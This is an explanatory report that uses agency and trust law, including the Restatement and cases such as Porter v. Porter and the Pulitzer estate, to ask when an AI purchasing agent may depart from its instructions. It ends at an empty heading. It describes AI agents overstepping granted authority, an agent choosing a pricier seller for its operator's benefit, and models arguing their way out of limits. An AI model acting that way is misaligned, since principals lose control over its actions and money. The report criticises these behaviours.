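# When an AI Agent Should Depart from Explicit Instructions to Serve Its Principal's Purpose

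## Instructions, purposes and the people who give them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as placing orders, sending messages, editing files or moving money. A chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. The person or organisation behind the task describes it in ordinary language and usually sets limits, like a price ceiling or a deadline. Occasionally, keeping to those limits prevents the person from getting what they wanted from the task. The agent can then follow the instructions and fail the person, or depart from them based on its own estimate of what the person would have preferred, which may be wrong.

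People who act for others have faced this problem for centuries. Brokers and trustees of family trusts also work under instructions that someone wrote earlier and with less information, and common-law courts have developed rules on when they may depart from those instructions. The rule that applies depends on why the instruction no longer seems to fit.

### Principals, agents and trustees

Two branches of law matter here, agency and trusts. Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. A Restatement summarizes American case law and is not a statute, but Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures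 widely treat this one as authoritative. An overview from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025), which covers English and American law, likewise describes agency as a relationship that rests on consent and is always fiduciary.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person's benefit. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent that is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference. Cheong and colleagues focus on four duties that an agent owes (loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience), which usually require the same action. The hard cases are those in which obeying the principal's words seems to conflict with being loyal to the principal.

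Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has "actual authority" to take an action when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes it to act that way. The agent therefore cannot justify an action just by saying it would be good for the principal, since the belief must be based on something the principal said or did. The belief must also still be reasonable when the agent acts, which may be days after the instruction arrived.

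The Maine Legislature's *§103. Definitions*, part of the state's version of a model law called the Uniform Trust Code, gives typical definitions of the three roles in a trust. The settlor creates the trust or puts property into it, for example by a will. The trustee manages the property. The beneficiary has a present or future interest in it. The terms of the trust are ordinarily the settlor's intent, as expressed in the trust document or established by other evidence that a court would admit, so they don't depend only on the document's wording.

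The main difference between agency and trusteeship here is whether the person who gave the instructions is still available. A principal keeps control and can revoke the agent's authority at any time, and the principal's death ends that authority once the agent has notice. A trust, however, may not begin to operate until the settlor dies. An agent in doubt can normally ask the principal, while a trustee often has nobody to ask except a court, which is one reason trust law is so useful on departing from clear terms. An AI agent usually has a living principal, but it may be working while the principal is asleep, which puts it in a position closer to the trustee's.

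### A clinic orders vaccine

This example was invented for this report, and later sections vary it. A clinic manager tells an AI purchasing agent to order 300 vaccine doses from supplier S, at most $40 a dose, by Friday, and to use no other supplier. The purpose is to have stock for the clinic's vaccination day on Monday.

"Instruction" here means everything the manager told the AI agent, including the limits and the prohibition. "Purpose" means the result the instruction was meant to bring about, which people also call its spirit. A "departure" is an act or omission that a clear instruction, properly read, does not allow. Buying from supplier T would be a departure, and so would buying nothing while S has 300 doses on sale at $38. The Maine Legislature similarly defines a trustee's "action" to include a failure to act.

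### Why no instruction covers every case

The manager's instruction is careful by the standards of everyday delegation, but it doesn't cover the possibility that S runs out or sells only in boxes of 40. It also doesn't rule out doses that expire on Sunday.

The manager could have written more detailed instructions, but only up to a point. Delegation saves effort only if describing the task takes less work than doing it, and nobody can write a clause for an event they haven't thought of. Extra clauses can also cause problems. The manager presumably added "Use no other supplier" to prevent some problem, perhaps after a bad batch from T last year, but that clause leaves the clinic without vaccine if S fails to deliver.

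Computer scientists call this difficulty under-specification. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) contrast a chess program with a self-driving car. Chess has a fixed board and rules and a clear goal, so the programmer can specify the objective completely and test the program until it performs. Nobody can do this for the car, because the best route might be the quickest, the shortest or one that avoids tolls, and a car that never leaves the garage is perfectly safe but useless. In such settings, there will often be a gap between what people want and the objective they wrote down. AI researchers originally called closing this gap the value alignment problem.

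Even a limit that seems too obvious to write down can fail to settle what an agent should do. Riedl and Desai suggest that a person who sends an AI agent to buy groceries, including eggs, probably implies "at the best cost". But if bird flu has just raised the price of eggs, it is unclear whether the agent should pay it or come back without a staple food. One shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees.

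*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of AI agents that handled a delegated task in ways the user had not expected. It excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. Its classifier found 4,367 posts with at least one qualifying failure, and the failures fell into 23 categories, including overstepping the authority the user had granted. That is under 3% of the posts, but the actual failure rate could be higher or lower. People post about what annoys them, coding communities were among the largest in the sample, and the classifier favoured precision and caught only about two thirds of the failures that human annotators identified. The study does show that these failures are common enough for users to complain about and take many forms. It also surveyed 73 experienced users,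 who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. If they are right, a principal cannot count on catching a bad departure afterwards.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

*The instruction is unclear.* "By Friday" might mean that the AI agent must place the order by Friday or that the doses must arrive by then. "At most $40 a dose" might or might not include delivery. If S charges $39 a dose plus $600 for refrigerated transport, the total is $12,300, or $41 a dose, which is over the limit only if the limit includes delivery. The law handles such cases through interpretation and implied authority, which is the part of actual authority that covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai use the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. An agent who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service,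 because the post has been unreliable lately, has probably acted within authority. An agent who spends $150 has not, and may owe the principal the extra $50. Interpretation has to come first because an agent who adopts a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction has not departed from it.

*The instruction is clear, but circumstances have changed.* On Thursday S announces that nothing will ship before Wednesday. T has 300 doses at $38 and can deliver on Saturday. Following the instruction would leave the clinic with no vaccine on Monday. Trust law deals with this through equitable deviation, which allows a court to let a trustee depart from a term when circumstances the settlor did not anticipate would make compliance defeat the trust's purposes. In agency law, section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement provides that actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which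 the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent to the agent's action.

Section 3.09 only takes authority away. It gives the AI agent a good reason not to place a useless order with S, but it does not authorize the agent to buy from T, which the manager explicitly ruled out. That authority has to come from somewhere else, most simply from the manager's reply to a message.

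*The instruction is clear, and the agent thinks it unwise.* Suppose S can deliver on time at $40, and T sells the same vaccine at $31. Buying from T would save $2,700. The agent should still obey, because section 8.09 requires an agent to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal. The duty of disclosure also requires it to pass on material facts, and the price difference may well be one. A human agent who finds the instruction unacceptable can also resign. But the choice of supplier belongs to the manager, who may have reasons not stated in the instruction.

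If the AI agent does as it was told, the clinic will have its vaccine on Monday, so complying loses only a saving the manager never asked for. This holds even if circumstances changed after the manager gave the order, for example because T cut its price on Wednesday. The useful test is whether complying would defeat the purpose of the instruction, not whether the agent has learned something new. The boundary between changed circumstances and disagreement probably deserves more care than any other in the design of AI agents, since almost any disagreement with an instruction can be redescribed as a discovery about the world.

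*Different people give conflicting instructions.* On Thursday the clinic's finance director tells the AI agent to keep the week's drug spending under $10,000. At $40 a dose, the manager's order comes to $12,000. Each instruction is fine on its own, but the agent cannot carry out both. It has to work out whose instructions count before it asks what anyone's purpose was. The duty in section 8.09 extends to instructions from people the principal has designated, so if the clinic is the principal, the agent needs to know which officers the clinic has put in charge of what. Two or more principals can also appoint one agent jointly. When an agent acts for several principals in a transaction between them, the American Law Institute's Restatement requires good faith, disclosure and fair dealing towards each. That rule is sound, but it does not rank their instructions.

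Trust law is more definite. The terms of a trust can give someone other than the acting trustee the power to direct the trustee on certain matters. Colorado's statute, in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 15-16-802*, calls that person a trust director, and the trustee who must follow the directions a directed trustee. AI agents badly need a similar arrangement, because both the business that deploys an agent in a product (the operator) and the person who uses the product (the user) give it instructions. Cheong and colleagues stress that the companies that trained and host the model have also shaped its behaviour, and consider it indeterminate who the principal is as a result.

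### Legal alignment

Using legal ideas to guide AI systems has become a research field called legal alignment. In their survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) define it as the study of how to design AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They distinguish it from AI regulation, which places requirements on the companies and people who build or use the systems. They present legal alignment as a minimum standard that complements other approaches to alignment.

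The survey divides the field into three pathways:

- **Legal rules as content.** The AI system complies with the law that would apply to a human doing the same job. A coding agent that builds a website, for example, respects copyright.
- **Legal methods as a guide to reasoning.** The AI system interprets its instructions with the techniques lawyers use on statutes and contracts. The survey's example is a system whose operator has told it to "respect privacy" and whose user wants to unmask anonymous social media accounts. The system would look at how similar cases came out and at what the privacy clause was for.
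- **Legal concepts and institutions as a blueprint.** Developers borrow the structures that law has built for relationships of trust. A personal assistant that handles someone's money would stay within a defined scope, avoid conflicts of interest and ask for clarification where necessary.

The second and third pathways bear most on when an AI agent should depart from its instructions. Deciding whether "$40 a dose" includes delivery is a matter of legal method, and deciding when the AI agent must stop and ask the manager is a matter of how agency is structured. The first pathway has some relevance to the clinic, since there may be laws on who can sell vaccines, but little to whether the AI agent may override a limit. Kolt and colleagues list how to get AI systems to obey both the letter and the spirit of the law among the field's open questions. The same question arises with the clinic's private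 instruction, except that the person who gave it can usually be reached by phone.

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because the American Law Institute's definition requires a person who consents to act, and AI systems are not at present legal persons. This report uses the doctrines of agency law as models for design, though there are doubts about how well legal duties fit software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly uses agency law to identify where AI agents create problems of information, discretion and loyalty. Desai and Riedl go further and treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", leaving engineers free to meet the specification by other means. A law firm would have to train its staff not to use unapproved suppliers, but the clinic's developer can withhold the AI agent's access to T's ordering system. The AI agent then could not disobey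 by ordering from T, but the clinic's refrigerator would be empty on Monday if S ran out and nobody was there to change the setting.

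## Reading an instruction as the principal would mean it

Suppose a clinic manager tells an AI agent to order a vaccine from supplier S and no other supplier, but a subsidiary runs S's warehouse, so the invoice would be in the subsidiary's name. Taken literally, the instruction might rule out the order, but no clinic manager would mean it that way, and an agent that places the order has done as it was told. Many apparent conflicts between an instruction's wording and its purpose disappear once the agent reads the instruction as the principal meant it.

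### The test in section 2.02

Section 2.02 of the Restatement of Agency, reprinted in full in Open Casebook's *Agency*, defines the scope of an agent's actual authority. Its first part allows the agent to do whatever the principal's communications designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those communications and objectives when deciding how to act.

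The second part defines a reasonable reading. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. For example, if a manager always means Friday noon when she says "Friday," an agent who knows this has a noon deadline. If the agent doesn't know what the principal means, it must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. That context includes any circumstances the agent has notice of and its fiduciary duty to the principal.

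Under the third part, the agent's view of the principal's objectives must fit what the principal has communicated. It must also be one that a reasonable person in the agent's position would infer from the circumstances that created the agency. An agent cannot attribute a goal to the principal just because it would be a good goal to have.

The principal therefore doesn't need to list every step. In Open Casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline for the trip but not a new gaming system. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, in which authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

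Incidental acts can have consequences the principal never thought about. In 2018 a federal appeals court cited the Restatement's comment on such acts in *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*. Homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered shingles and opened the packages, which had contract terms printed on them. According to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), the issue was whether those terms bound the homeowners. An AI purchasing agent that ticks a box to accept a supplier's conditions raises much the same issue.

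What counts as reasonable also depends on what the agent has heard. In a variant of the courier example, Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who wants an urgent document sent and sets no price limit. They think the assistant probably has authority to pick a $150 service over a $100 one. The assistant might well lack that authority if the boss had complained about courier bills the week before.

The agent must also actually hold the belief it relies on. Open Casebook describes a problem from the Restatement in which a photographer's business manager may endorse and deposit checks from publishers and understands that her authority stops there. She endorses a check with a statement on the back that endorsement releases all claims. Under the wording of section 2.02, she has no actual authority to release the photographer's claims, because she never believed she had it.

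That half of the test is hard to apply to software. Kolt notes that how to find out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question, and its beliefs are presumably no easier to establish. The reasonable-person half is easier to apply, because a reviewer can judge whether the AI agent's reading was reasonable from the messages and records it had at the time, without determining what went on inside the system.

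### The menagerie

A few invented cases about an agent who acts for the owner of a menagerie show how the test works.

An owner tells an agent, "Buy no more horses," and then a horse dies. Whether the agent may replace it depends on what the owner meant, and the instruction could mean at least two things. If the owner said it while looking at a full stable, it most naturally means that the agent should not increase the number of horses, so the agent can buy a replacement without departing from the instruction. If the owner had just been complaining about the price of hay, the instruction forbids a replacement. An agent that can't tell which the owner meant should probably leave the stall empty for now, since it can still buy a horse next week.

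In the next case, the agent finds a horse at a bargain price. The agent should normally tell the owner about the horse but not buy it, even if the agent is sure the owner would be delighted. People who forbid purchases generally know that bargains exist, and a ban with an exception for every good price would do very little. If the owner was talking about the number of horses, the death of a horse bears on what the instruction means, but a low price normally bears only on whether the instruction is wise. The exception is when the owner said that horses had become too expensive and the agent should buy no more of them, because then the instruction was about price.

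Suppose an agent has broad discretion over what to buy, and it buys cobras when the owner was hoping for something more like a llama. The owner may be appalled, but the agent's authority depends on what it could reasonably believe when it bought the snakes. Desai and Riedl, drawing on the Restatement's comments, likewise note that a principal who grants broad discretion may regret it in hindsight but is still bound by the agent's reasonable acts.

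Still, broad wording does not justify buying snakes if the agent knows that the owner is terrified of them and would never have meant to include them. Buying cobras would also be unreasonable if the owner had hired the agent to stock a petting zoo.

Agents should not always read broad instructions narrowly. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, led the drafting of this Restatement as its Reporter. In a passage that Kolt quotes from *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014), she observes that principals are sometimes vague on purpose, because they think the agent's training will put it in a better position to decide when the time comes. An agent that treats deliberate vagueness as a mistake, and buys nothing without a specific order, also misreads the instruction.

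In the last case, the agent knows that the owner would prefer one buyer, but someone else offers the same price and the agent thinks the preference is silly. Kolt quotes DeMott's question of whether an agent may disregard known preferences "when immaterial to the principal's economic interests" and, in the agent's view, misguided. Section 2.02 strongly suggests that it may not. The agent is supposed to infer what the owner wants, and here it already knows. The test isn't limited to financial wishes, and people are entitled to care where their animals end up. An AI agent that ranked offers by price alone would wrongly ignore the owner's preference.

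### The patrol and the general

The stakes are higher when a patrol ordered to observe and report back comes upon an unguarded enemy general. Any commander would seem to want the general captured, and the patrol could easily argue that the orders omit this only because nobody expected the opportunity.

The patrol may not know why it should hold back. Headquarters may be reading the general's messages, or the general may be on the way to secret surrender talks. An attack planned for the next morning may depend on the enemy suspecting nothing. Commanders have good reason to keep such things from a patrol, since the enemy might capture and question its members. So the absence of a stated reason for holding back is very weak evidence that there was none. The target's importance makes the bold reading tempting, but it also makes it more likely that someone at headquarters already has plans for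 the general.

An agent may know less than its principal about the wider situation, although discussions of agency usually start from the opposite problem. Kolt, for example, begins with agents who know more about their own abilities and efforts than their principals do. The patrol knows more than its commander about one clearing in a wood, but much less about the war. Similarly, the clinic's AI agent can see that supplier T has stock, but may not know that the clinic is in a legal dispute with T. A human purchasing clerk might have heard about the dispute over lunch. The AI agent has only the text and records that somebody gave it access to, so its failure to think of a reason for an instruction is weak evidence that none exists.

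Agents should sometimes do more than the minimum. If a patrol's briefing had explained that the aim was to capture senior officers, the patrol would be wrong to go home and write a report. But something the commander communicated must support the bolder reading, however valuable the capture would be.

### What the principal wants now

The principal remains in charge after giving an agent instructions. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes the agent as an extension of the principal, unlike some other fiduciaries, who are substitutes and must act in the beneficiary's best interests. An agent has to interpret its instructions faithfully, as it reasonably understands the principal would wish when it decides how to act. The principal's present wishes therefore take priority over both the agent's opinion of what would be good for the principal and what the principal wanted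 when giving the instruction.

DeMott points out in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a principal can give an agent new binding instructions partway through the work, even if this breaches an earlier contract between them. Agency law thus gives effect to people's changes of mind more readily than other areas of law may.

An agent should act on the principal's present wishes only if it can reasonably infer them from what the principal has said or done. Suppose the menagerie's owner says "buy no more horses" in January, when the stable is full, then builds a second stable in March and starts asking what horses cost. This conduct is evidence that the owner's wishes have changed. It probably obliges the agent to raise the subject, but it probably doesn't authorize the agent to buy more horses.

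An agent who picks a meaning that the words allow, while knowing that the principal meant something else, has not complied with the instruction. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and takes the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Both prices are under the limit, but the user presumably wanted to pay as little as possible, and a human agent who chose the higher price for that reason would have breached the duty of loyalty.

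Kolt quotes DeMott's principle that an agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. A price limit leaves a gap that is especially tempting to exploit. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, which DeMott discusses, customers named a price for a hotel room, and Priceline accepted only if it could get the room for less. It kept the difference, in addition to its disclosed fee, without telling them. The customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent. If it was, keeping the difference would have been a routine breach of duty.

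Art auction houses are more open about it. Their contracts with sellers reserve rights such as consulting experts about a work, and DeMott cites a case in which the house could do so even if the seller explicitly objected. A seller can read that clause before signing, but the user in the $500 example may never learn that the $425 offer existed.

### Can an agent read any limit away?

If an agent can read "buy no more horses" as permitting the purchase of a horse, it might be able to find an exception to any instruction by describing the purpose broadly enough. The manager wants to vaccinate patients on Monday and T has vaccine, so the agent could read "use no other supplier" as "use no other supplier unless S lets us down". By the same method, it could treat the cap of $40 a dose as advice and the figure of 300 doses as an estimate.

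Section 2.02 rules out much of this. If an AI agent knows the manager meant the ban on other suppliers to be absolute, it must follow that meaning even if another would be better. If it doesn't know, it can rely on its own reading only if a reasonable person in its position would share it. Such a person would notice that the manager wrote no exception, and that a shortage at S is the most obvious reason to use another supplier, so a ban that lapsed during shortages would restrain little. The agent must also infer the purpose from what the manager communicated and the circumstances in which it received the job. That job was to buy vaccine from S within certain limits, and the agent cannot set those limits aside by appealing to public health in general.

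An agent has no authority to correct an instruction merely because it thinks the instruction is mistaken. DeMott calls it "antithetical to the principal's control" for an agent to decide alone to disregard lawful instructions or to redefine its own authority. This holds even for agents with broad discretion. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!*, a Delaware court held that Yahoo's chief executive may have breached her duty by not following the board's directives on hiring a second-in-command.

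In *Fuller v. Ellis* (1867), Judge Wilson considered a man in Vermont who was helping to sell someone else's horses under special instructions. The man relied on a "fair interpretation" of his authority. The court applied the rule that an agent whose instructions limit his authority must follow them faithfully and is responsible for the consequences if he exceeds them unnecessarily.

The objection still partly holds, particularly for AI agents. The agent interprets its instructions first, and a court or an angry principal judges that reading only later. A human agent has a reason to be careful in the meantime, because they may lose money or their job if they overreach. Desai and Riedl point out that software has no such concern. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for almost any reading of almost any sentence, so the fact that it can argue from the principal's purpose is very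 weak evidence that its reading is right. Developers who borrow this test would do well to require specific support in what the principal said or did for a reading that releases the AI agent from a limit, and much less support for one that keeps the agent within it. The clinic would miss some useful purchases, but the manager can always loosen a limit that turns out to be too tight.

### Does the $40 cap include shipping?

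S quoted $39 a dose plus $600 for refrigerated transport, which comes to $12,300 for 300 doses. That total is over the manager's cap only if the cap includes delivery.

The vaccine has to be delivered to be of use on Monday, so arranging refrigerated transport is incidental to the task, much like the workers' housing in *Castillo*. The AI agent may therefore buy transport, but this doesn't settle whether the cost counts towards the cap.

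The AI agent should look first for a known meaning. Suppose the manager approved the last three vaccine orders at just under the cap, with freight as a separate line each time. That would be good evidence that the cap applies only to the price of the vaccine, since, as DeMott notes, a principal's failure to object can reasonably lead an agent to understand its authority more broadly. If the order instead refers to a budget line reading "vaccine, delivered: $12,000", the cap includes shipping, and the AI agent can pay at most $300 for transport at S's price.

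If the records don't show what the principal meant, the agent should consider how a reasonable purchasing agent would read the instruction. "$40 a dose" sounds like a unit price, and S quotes its vaccine by the dose and its transport by the order. But people set caps to control what they spend, and extras can add a lot to the bill.

The answer therefore depends on the size of the shipping charge. At $600, shipping adds about 5% to the bill, and it is reasonable to treat it as a separate cost. At $6,000, the vaccine would cost $59 a dose delivered. A reasonable agent would realize that a manager who didn't mention shipping was assuming an ordinary charge, and would not treat the cap as permission to pay that much.

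If the company that operates the AI agent earns a commission on every completed order, the agent's fiduciary duty forbids it to treat that commission as a reason to prefer the reading that lets the order go through.

On these facts alone, the order at $39 plus $600 is probably within the AI agent's authority. The law also gives a human agent some protection if the manager meant the other thing. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, a dispute over the terms of a ship's charter, the court stated that when an instruction is ambiguous and the agent adopts a permissible reading in good faith, the principal cannot disown the act. That rule decides who bears the loss from a misunderstanding, but it is a poor excuse for an AI agent that could have checked with the manager in a short message.

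Now suppose S offers free delivery but charges $41 a dose. The total is again $12,300, and the clinic gets the same vaccine on the same day. But $41 is over the cap on either reading, so unless the manager has indicated that the figure is only approximate, this order would be a departure. The AI agent may well be right that the manager would not care, but the instruction would not authorize the order, so the agent would need the manager's agreement beforehand or ratification afterwards.

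## When new circumstances justify departing from a clear term

Clear instructions can still go wrong. If supplier S recalls its only batch of vaccine, no reasonable reading of "use no other supplier" will let the agent get vaccine to the clinic by Monday.

Trust law handles such cases through equitable deviation. The traditional test, which the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine quoted in *Porter v. Porter* (1941), is section 167(1) of the Restatement of Trusts. It has three elements:

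- There are circumstances that the settlor did not know about and did not anticipate.
- Because of those circumstances, complying with the term would "defeat or substantially impair" the accomplishment of the trust's purposes.
- The change is necessary to carry out those purposes. If so, the court may permit even an act that the trust forbids.

The settlor's failure to anticipate an event matters because a term is good evidence of what the settlor wanted in the situations the settlor had in mind, but weaker evidence in others. Computer scientists have formalized this idea as inverse reward design. If the settlor foresaw an event and wrote the term anyway, the settlor presumably meant the term to cover it. For example, a clinic manager who writes "use no other supplier, even if S runs out" has already decided what the AI agent should do in a shortage, so a shortage does not justify departing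 from the instruction.

### Curtiss v. Brown

An early source of the doctrine is *Curtiss v. Brown*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1862. James Curtiss had lost a lot of land in Chicago to his creditors. In 1843 his wife Mary gave up her potential widow's claim on it in return for two city blocks, which the new owner placed in trust for her. The couple dictated the terms. Mary could not sell or mortgage her income in advance, and James was to have authority over the property "in no event whatever."

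In 1852 James wrote a petition in both their names, asking a court to allow a sale because the land had become valuable but produced nothing. The trustee did not object, and the court allowed the sale and ordered that the proceeds go to Mary. By the time Mary, now a widow, asked the Illinois Supreme Court to undo that order, the buyers had held the land for many years and the money was gone.

Her lawyers argued that no court could ever alter such a trust. Chief Justice Caton rejected the idea that a trust's terms are "like iron bands, rigid and unyielding". He asked whether someone with an interest in land worth $100,000 should have to die of poverty in the street because no court could relax the deed's terms. In such an emergency, he wrote, the court must take the settlor's place and do "what he would have dictated had he anticipated the emergency".

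Caton nevertheless thought this particular sale had been a mistake. Nobody had proved that the land was unproductive or that the money would earn more elsewhere. The order had also exposed the money to James's influence, although the trust was supposed to guard against his improvidence. The court would have reversed the order if that could still have helped Mary, but by then a reversal could only have hurt the buyers. So an early precedent for the power to depart from a trust's terms is also an example of that power being misused, on a request that nobody opposed. An AI agent that wires the clinic's money to the wrong supplier creates a similar problem, because discovering the mistake later will not bring the money back.

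### Porter v. Porter

In 1912 William Porter put securities with a face value of $140,000 into an irrevocable trust for his own benefit. He was to receive the income for life and could leave the property by will. The trust permitted only cautious investments: government and municipal bonds, loans secured by first mortgages on real estate, and corporate first mortgage bonds with no default on interest in the five years before purchase. From 1933 Porter and a Boston trust company were the two trustees.

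The trustees asked the court for permission to buy stocks and asked whether the five-year condition ruled out newly issued bonds. Everyone with an interest in the trust supported the request, including the guardian for possible future beneficiaries. The Supreme Judicial Court of Maine said this gave it a "duty of particular vigilance", because no lawyer was there to argue the other side.

The court refused to allow stocks. The trustees argued only that stocks might bring in more, not that sound bonds had become hard to find. Porter was receiving about $3,200 a year and described the fund as practically the biggest part of his livelihood. But the trustees had left about $42,000 uninvested, although the trust required them to keep everything invested. Putting that money into permitted bonds would have added at least $1,000 a year, an increase of over 30%. The trustees, including Porter, had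 caused part of the shortfall they wanted the court to fix.

There was also very little evidence of an emergency. Porter had told the court that he had no profession, but the record did not show his age, his health, whether he had a family to support or whether he owned anything else. The trustees' lawyers talked about inflation and the dislocation of the world economy, but the court replied that the question was whether Porter himself faced an emergency.

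The court relied on a comment in the Restatement that a court will not allow a departure "merely because such deviation would be more advantageous to the beneficiaries". The Restatement illustrates this with a trust whose money may go only into railroad bonds. The bonds of electric companies turn out to be just as safe and pay more, but the trustee must still invest only in railroad bonds. The court also quoted Bogert's treatise on trusts, which explains that following such a direction still gives the beneficiary some income and all the benefit the settlor intended. A better investment would give the beneficiary more than the settlor offered.

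But the trustees won on the five-year condition. Many sound companies were then calling in their old bonds and issuing new ones at lower interest rates. The trust company's lawyers had advised that a new bond might not qualify until it had been outstanding for five years. On that reading, the trustees could not replace a called bond with a new one from the same company, however reliable the company had been. The court thought this too narrow because the condition was meant to test the company's record and financial stability. A new issue could therefore qualify if the company had paid its interest without default for five years on either the old bonds or the new ones. The mortgaged property also had to be worth at least as much, relative to the debt, as it had been for the earlier issue.

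The court based both parts of its judgment on the settlor's purpose, which was safe income. A new bond from a company with a clean record meets Porter's condition when the condition is read in light of that purpose. Stocks are not on his list under any reading, and the trust was still producing safe income without them. The court was therefore willing to use the purpose to interpret the bond condition, but not to add a new class of investments because it might do better.

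Porter was alive, wanted the change and asked for it in person, but the court held that the parties' consent made no difference because nobody had the power to rewrite an irrevocable trust by agreement. That limit does not apply to the clinic manager, who can change an instruction at any time with a short message. The warning about unopposed requests does apply to AI agents, because an agent that decides alone whether to depart considers only the arguments it has thought of itself. If it is already inclined to depart, it will probably have thought of fairly good arguments for doing so.

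### How much harm is enough?

Two cases on inflation show that meeting the "substantially impair" standard depends partly on evidence. In *Mayo*, a Minnesota case, the terms of two family trusts barred the trustees from buying stocks. The court allowed them to buy stocks anyway, because inflation had made it likely that within 20 years the assets would be worth less than a quarter of their value at the donor's death.

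A Missouri company that ran two cemeteries asked for the same freedom and cited *Mayo*. Agreements from 1904 and 1922 limited its maintenance fund, by then about $528,000, to certain bonds and local mortgages. The fund had earned between 2.55% and 3.10% a year. A trial judge allowed the fund to buy stocks, but the Supreme Court of Missouri reversed in *Troost Avenue Cemetery Co. v. First National Bank of Kansas City* (1966).

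The company's figures did not show that the fund was failing to maintain the cemeteries. The company's list of expenses included items unrelated to upkeep, such as most of the utility bills, and its accountant could not separate them. According to the state's Attorney General, the company also had enough land left to keep selling plots for up to fifty more years. The Supreme Court of Missouri sent the case back so the company could produce better evidence.

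The two outcomes seem to differ largely because of the quality of the numbers. Even so, *Trust Termination and Modification* reports that courts have not decided cases like *Mayo* consistently. An AI agent that claims an instruction has become unworkable should at least be able to state what will go wrong, by when, and how it knows.

Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911 and left his shares in the company that published the New York *World* in trust. He allowed the trustees to sell his shares in a St. Louis newspaper company but barred them from selling those in the *World*'s publisher "under any circumstances whatever". In 1931 the trustees, by then three of his sons, asked to sell the *World* and its sister papers anyway.

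According to the Surrogate's Court in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, the papers had lost an average of about $812,000 a year from 1926 to 1930. The loss in 1930 was nearly $2 million, despite $1.25 million in cost cuts, and the estimated loss for 1931 was $2.5 million. The company's reserves would last about three months. The trustees had hired advertising and circulation specialists but had failed to stop the decline.

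Surrogate Foley, a New York probate judge, held that the trustees could take part in a sale. He reasoned that Pulitzer's dominant purpose must have been to give his children a fair income and pass the property on intact, and that a man of such ability could not have wanted the papers to continue out of "mere vanity" until they had destroyed the whole investment. But Pulitzer had also written that the *World* should continue as a public institution "from motives higher than mere gain", so Foley's choice of purpose is open to argument, and a similar difficulty arose over the Barnes Foundation's art collection. Still, a newspaper with three months of money left was unlikely to serve either of Pulitzer's purposes.

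A more serious difficulty is that Foley did not treat the losses as unforeseeable. He wrote that Pulitzer, despite his optimism, "must have contemplated" that the papers might become entirely unprofitable. If so, the ban on a sale in any circumstances looks deliberate, and section 167 would hardly help the trustees. Foley relied instead on a power of sale implied by law in cases of necessity. An appellate court affirmed the decision, as he noted in a later ruling on the same trust, *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1934).

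Foley gave the trustees general authority to sell but refused to approve the contract they had brought him, because his court had no jurisdiction over the internal affairs of a company that the trust only partly owned. Other bidders had appeared in the meantime, including a group of the papers' veteran employees. The reasons for setting aside the ban on selling did not establish that this buyer's offer was good, and the trustees and directors were still responsible for deciding whether to accept it.

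### Distress as an emergency

In *Thorne v. Continental* (Illinois, 1958), the court stretched the idea of an emergency much further. Paley summarizes the facts in *Trusts* (1959). Montgomery Ward Thorne's father had left property in trust for him and his mother. Thorne died in unusual circumstances, and his will gave part of his interest in the trust to his fiancée and her mother. His own mother contested the will, and the dispute became intensely bitter. She then settled and asked the court to order the trustee, a bank, to pay for the settlement out of the trust's capital.

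The bank objected that this was an expensive whim, not an emergency. The trust also had spendthrift provisions, which stop a beneficiary from transferring an interest in advance. But the appeals court approved the payments. It held that an emergency did not have to be financial, and that Mrs. Thorne faced an emotional one that could be far more devastating.

The court's best argument was that the father's main purpose had been the welfare of his wife and son, and that the remaining capital was hers in any case, so she was paying for peace largely with her own money. But the court also conceded that what the father would have done was pure speculation. Under *Curtiss*, courts were supposed to do what the settlor would have dictated, and it is hard to see how a court can do that after such a concession.

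*Thorne* is a particularly poor model for an AI agent. If distress alone justified departing from a limit, anyone could get around the limit by claiming to be desperate, because the agent usually has no way to check. *Thorne* also did not end the Illinois rule against deviating from a trust for mere advantage. In a later case, which the Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Appellate Court* summarizes, a church that was one of three remaining beneficiaries asked the court to change a trust. The court held that it was inappropriate to deviate from the trust because doing so would be more advantageous to the beneficiaries.

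### The threshold falls

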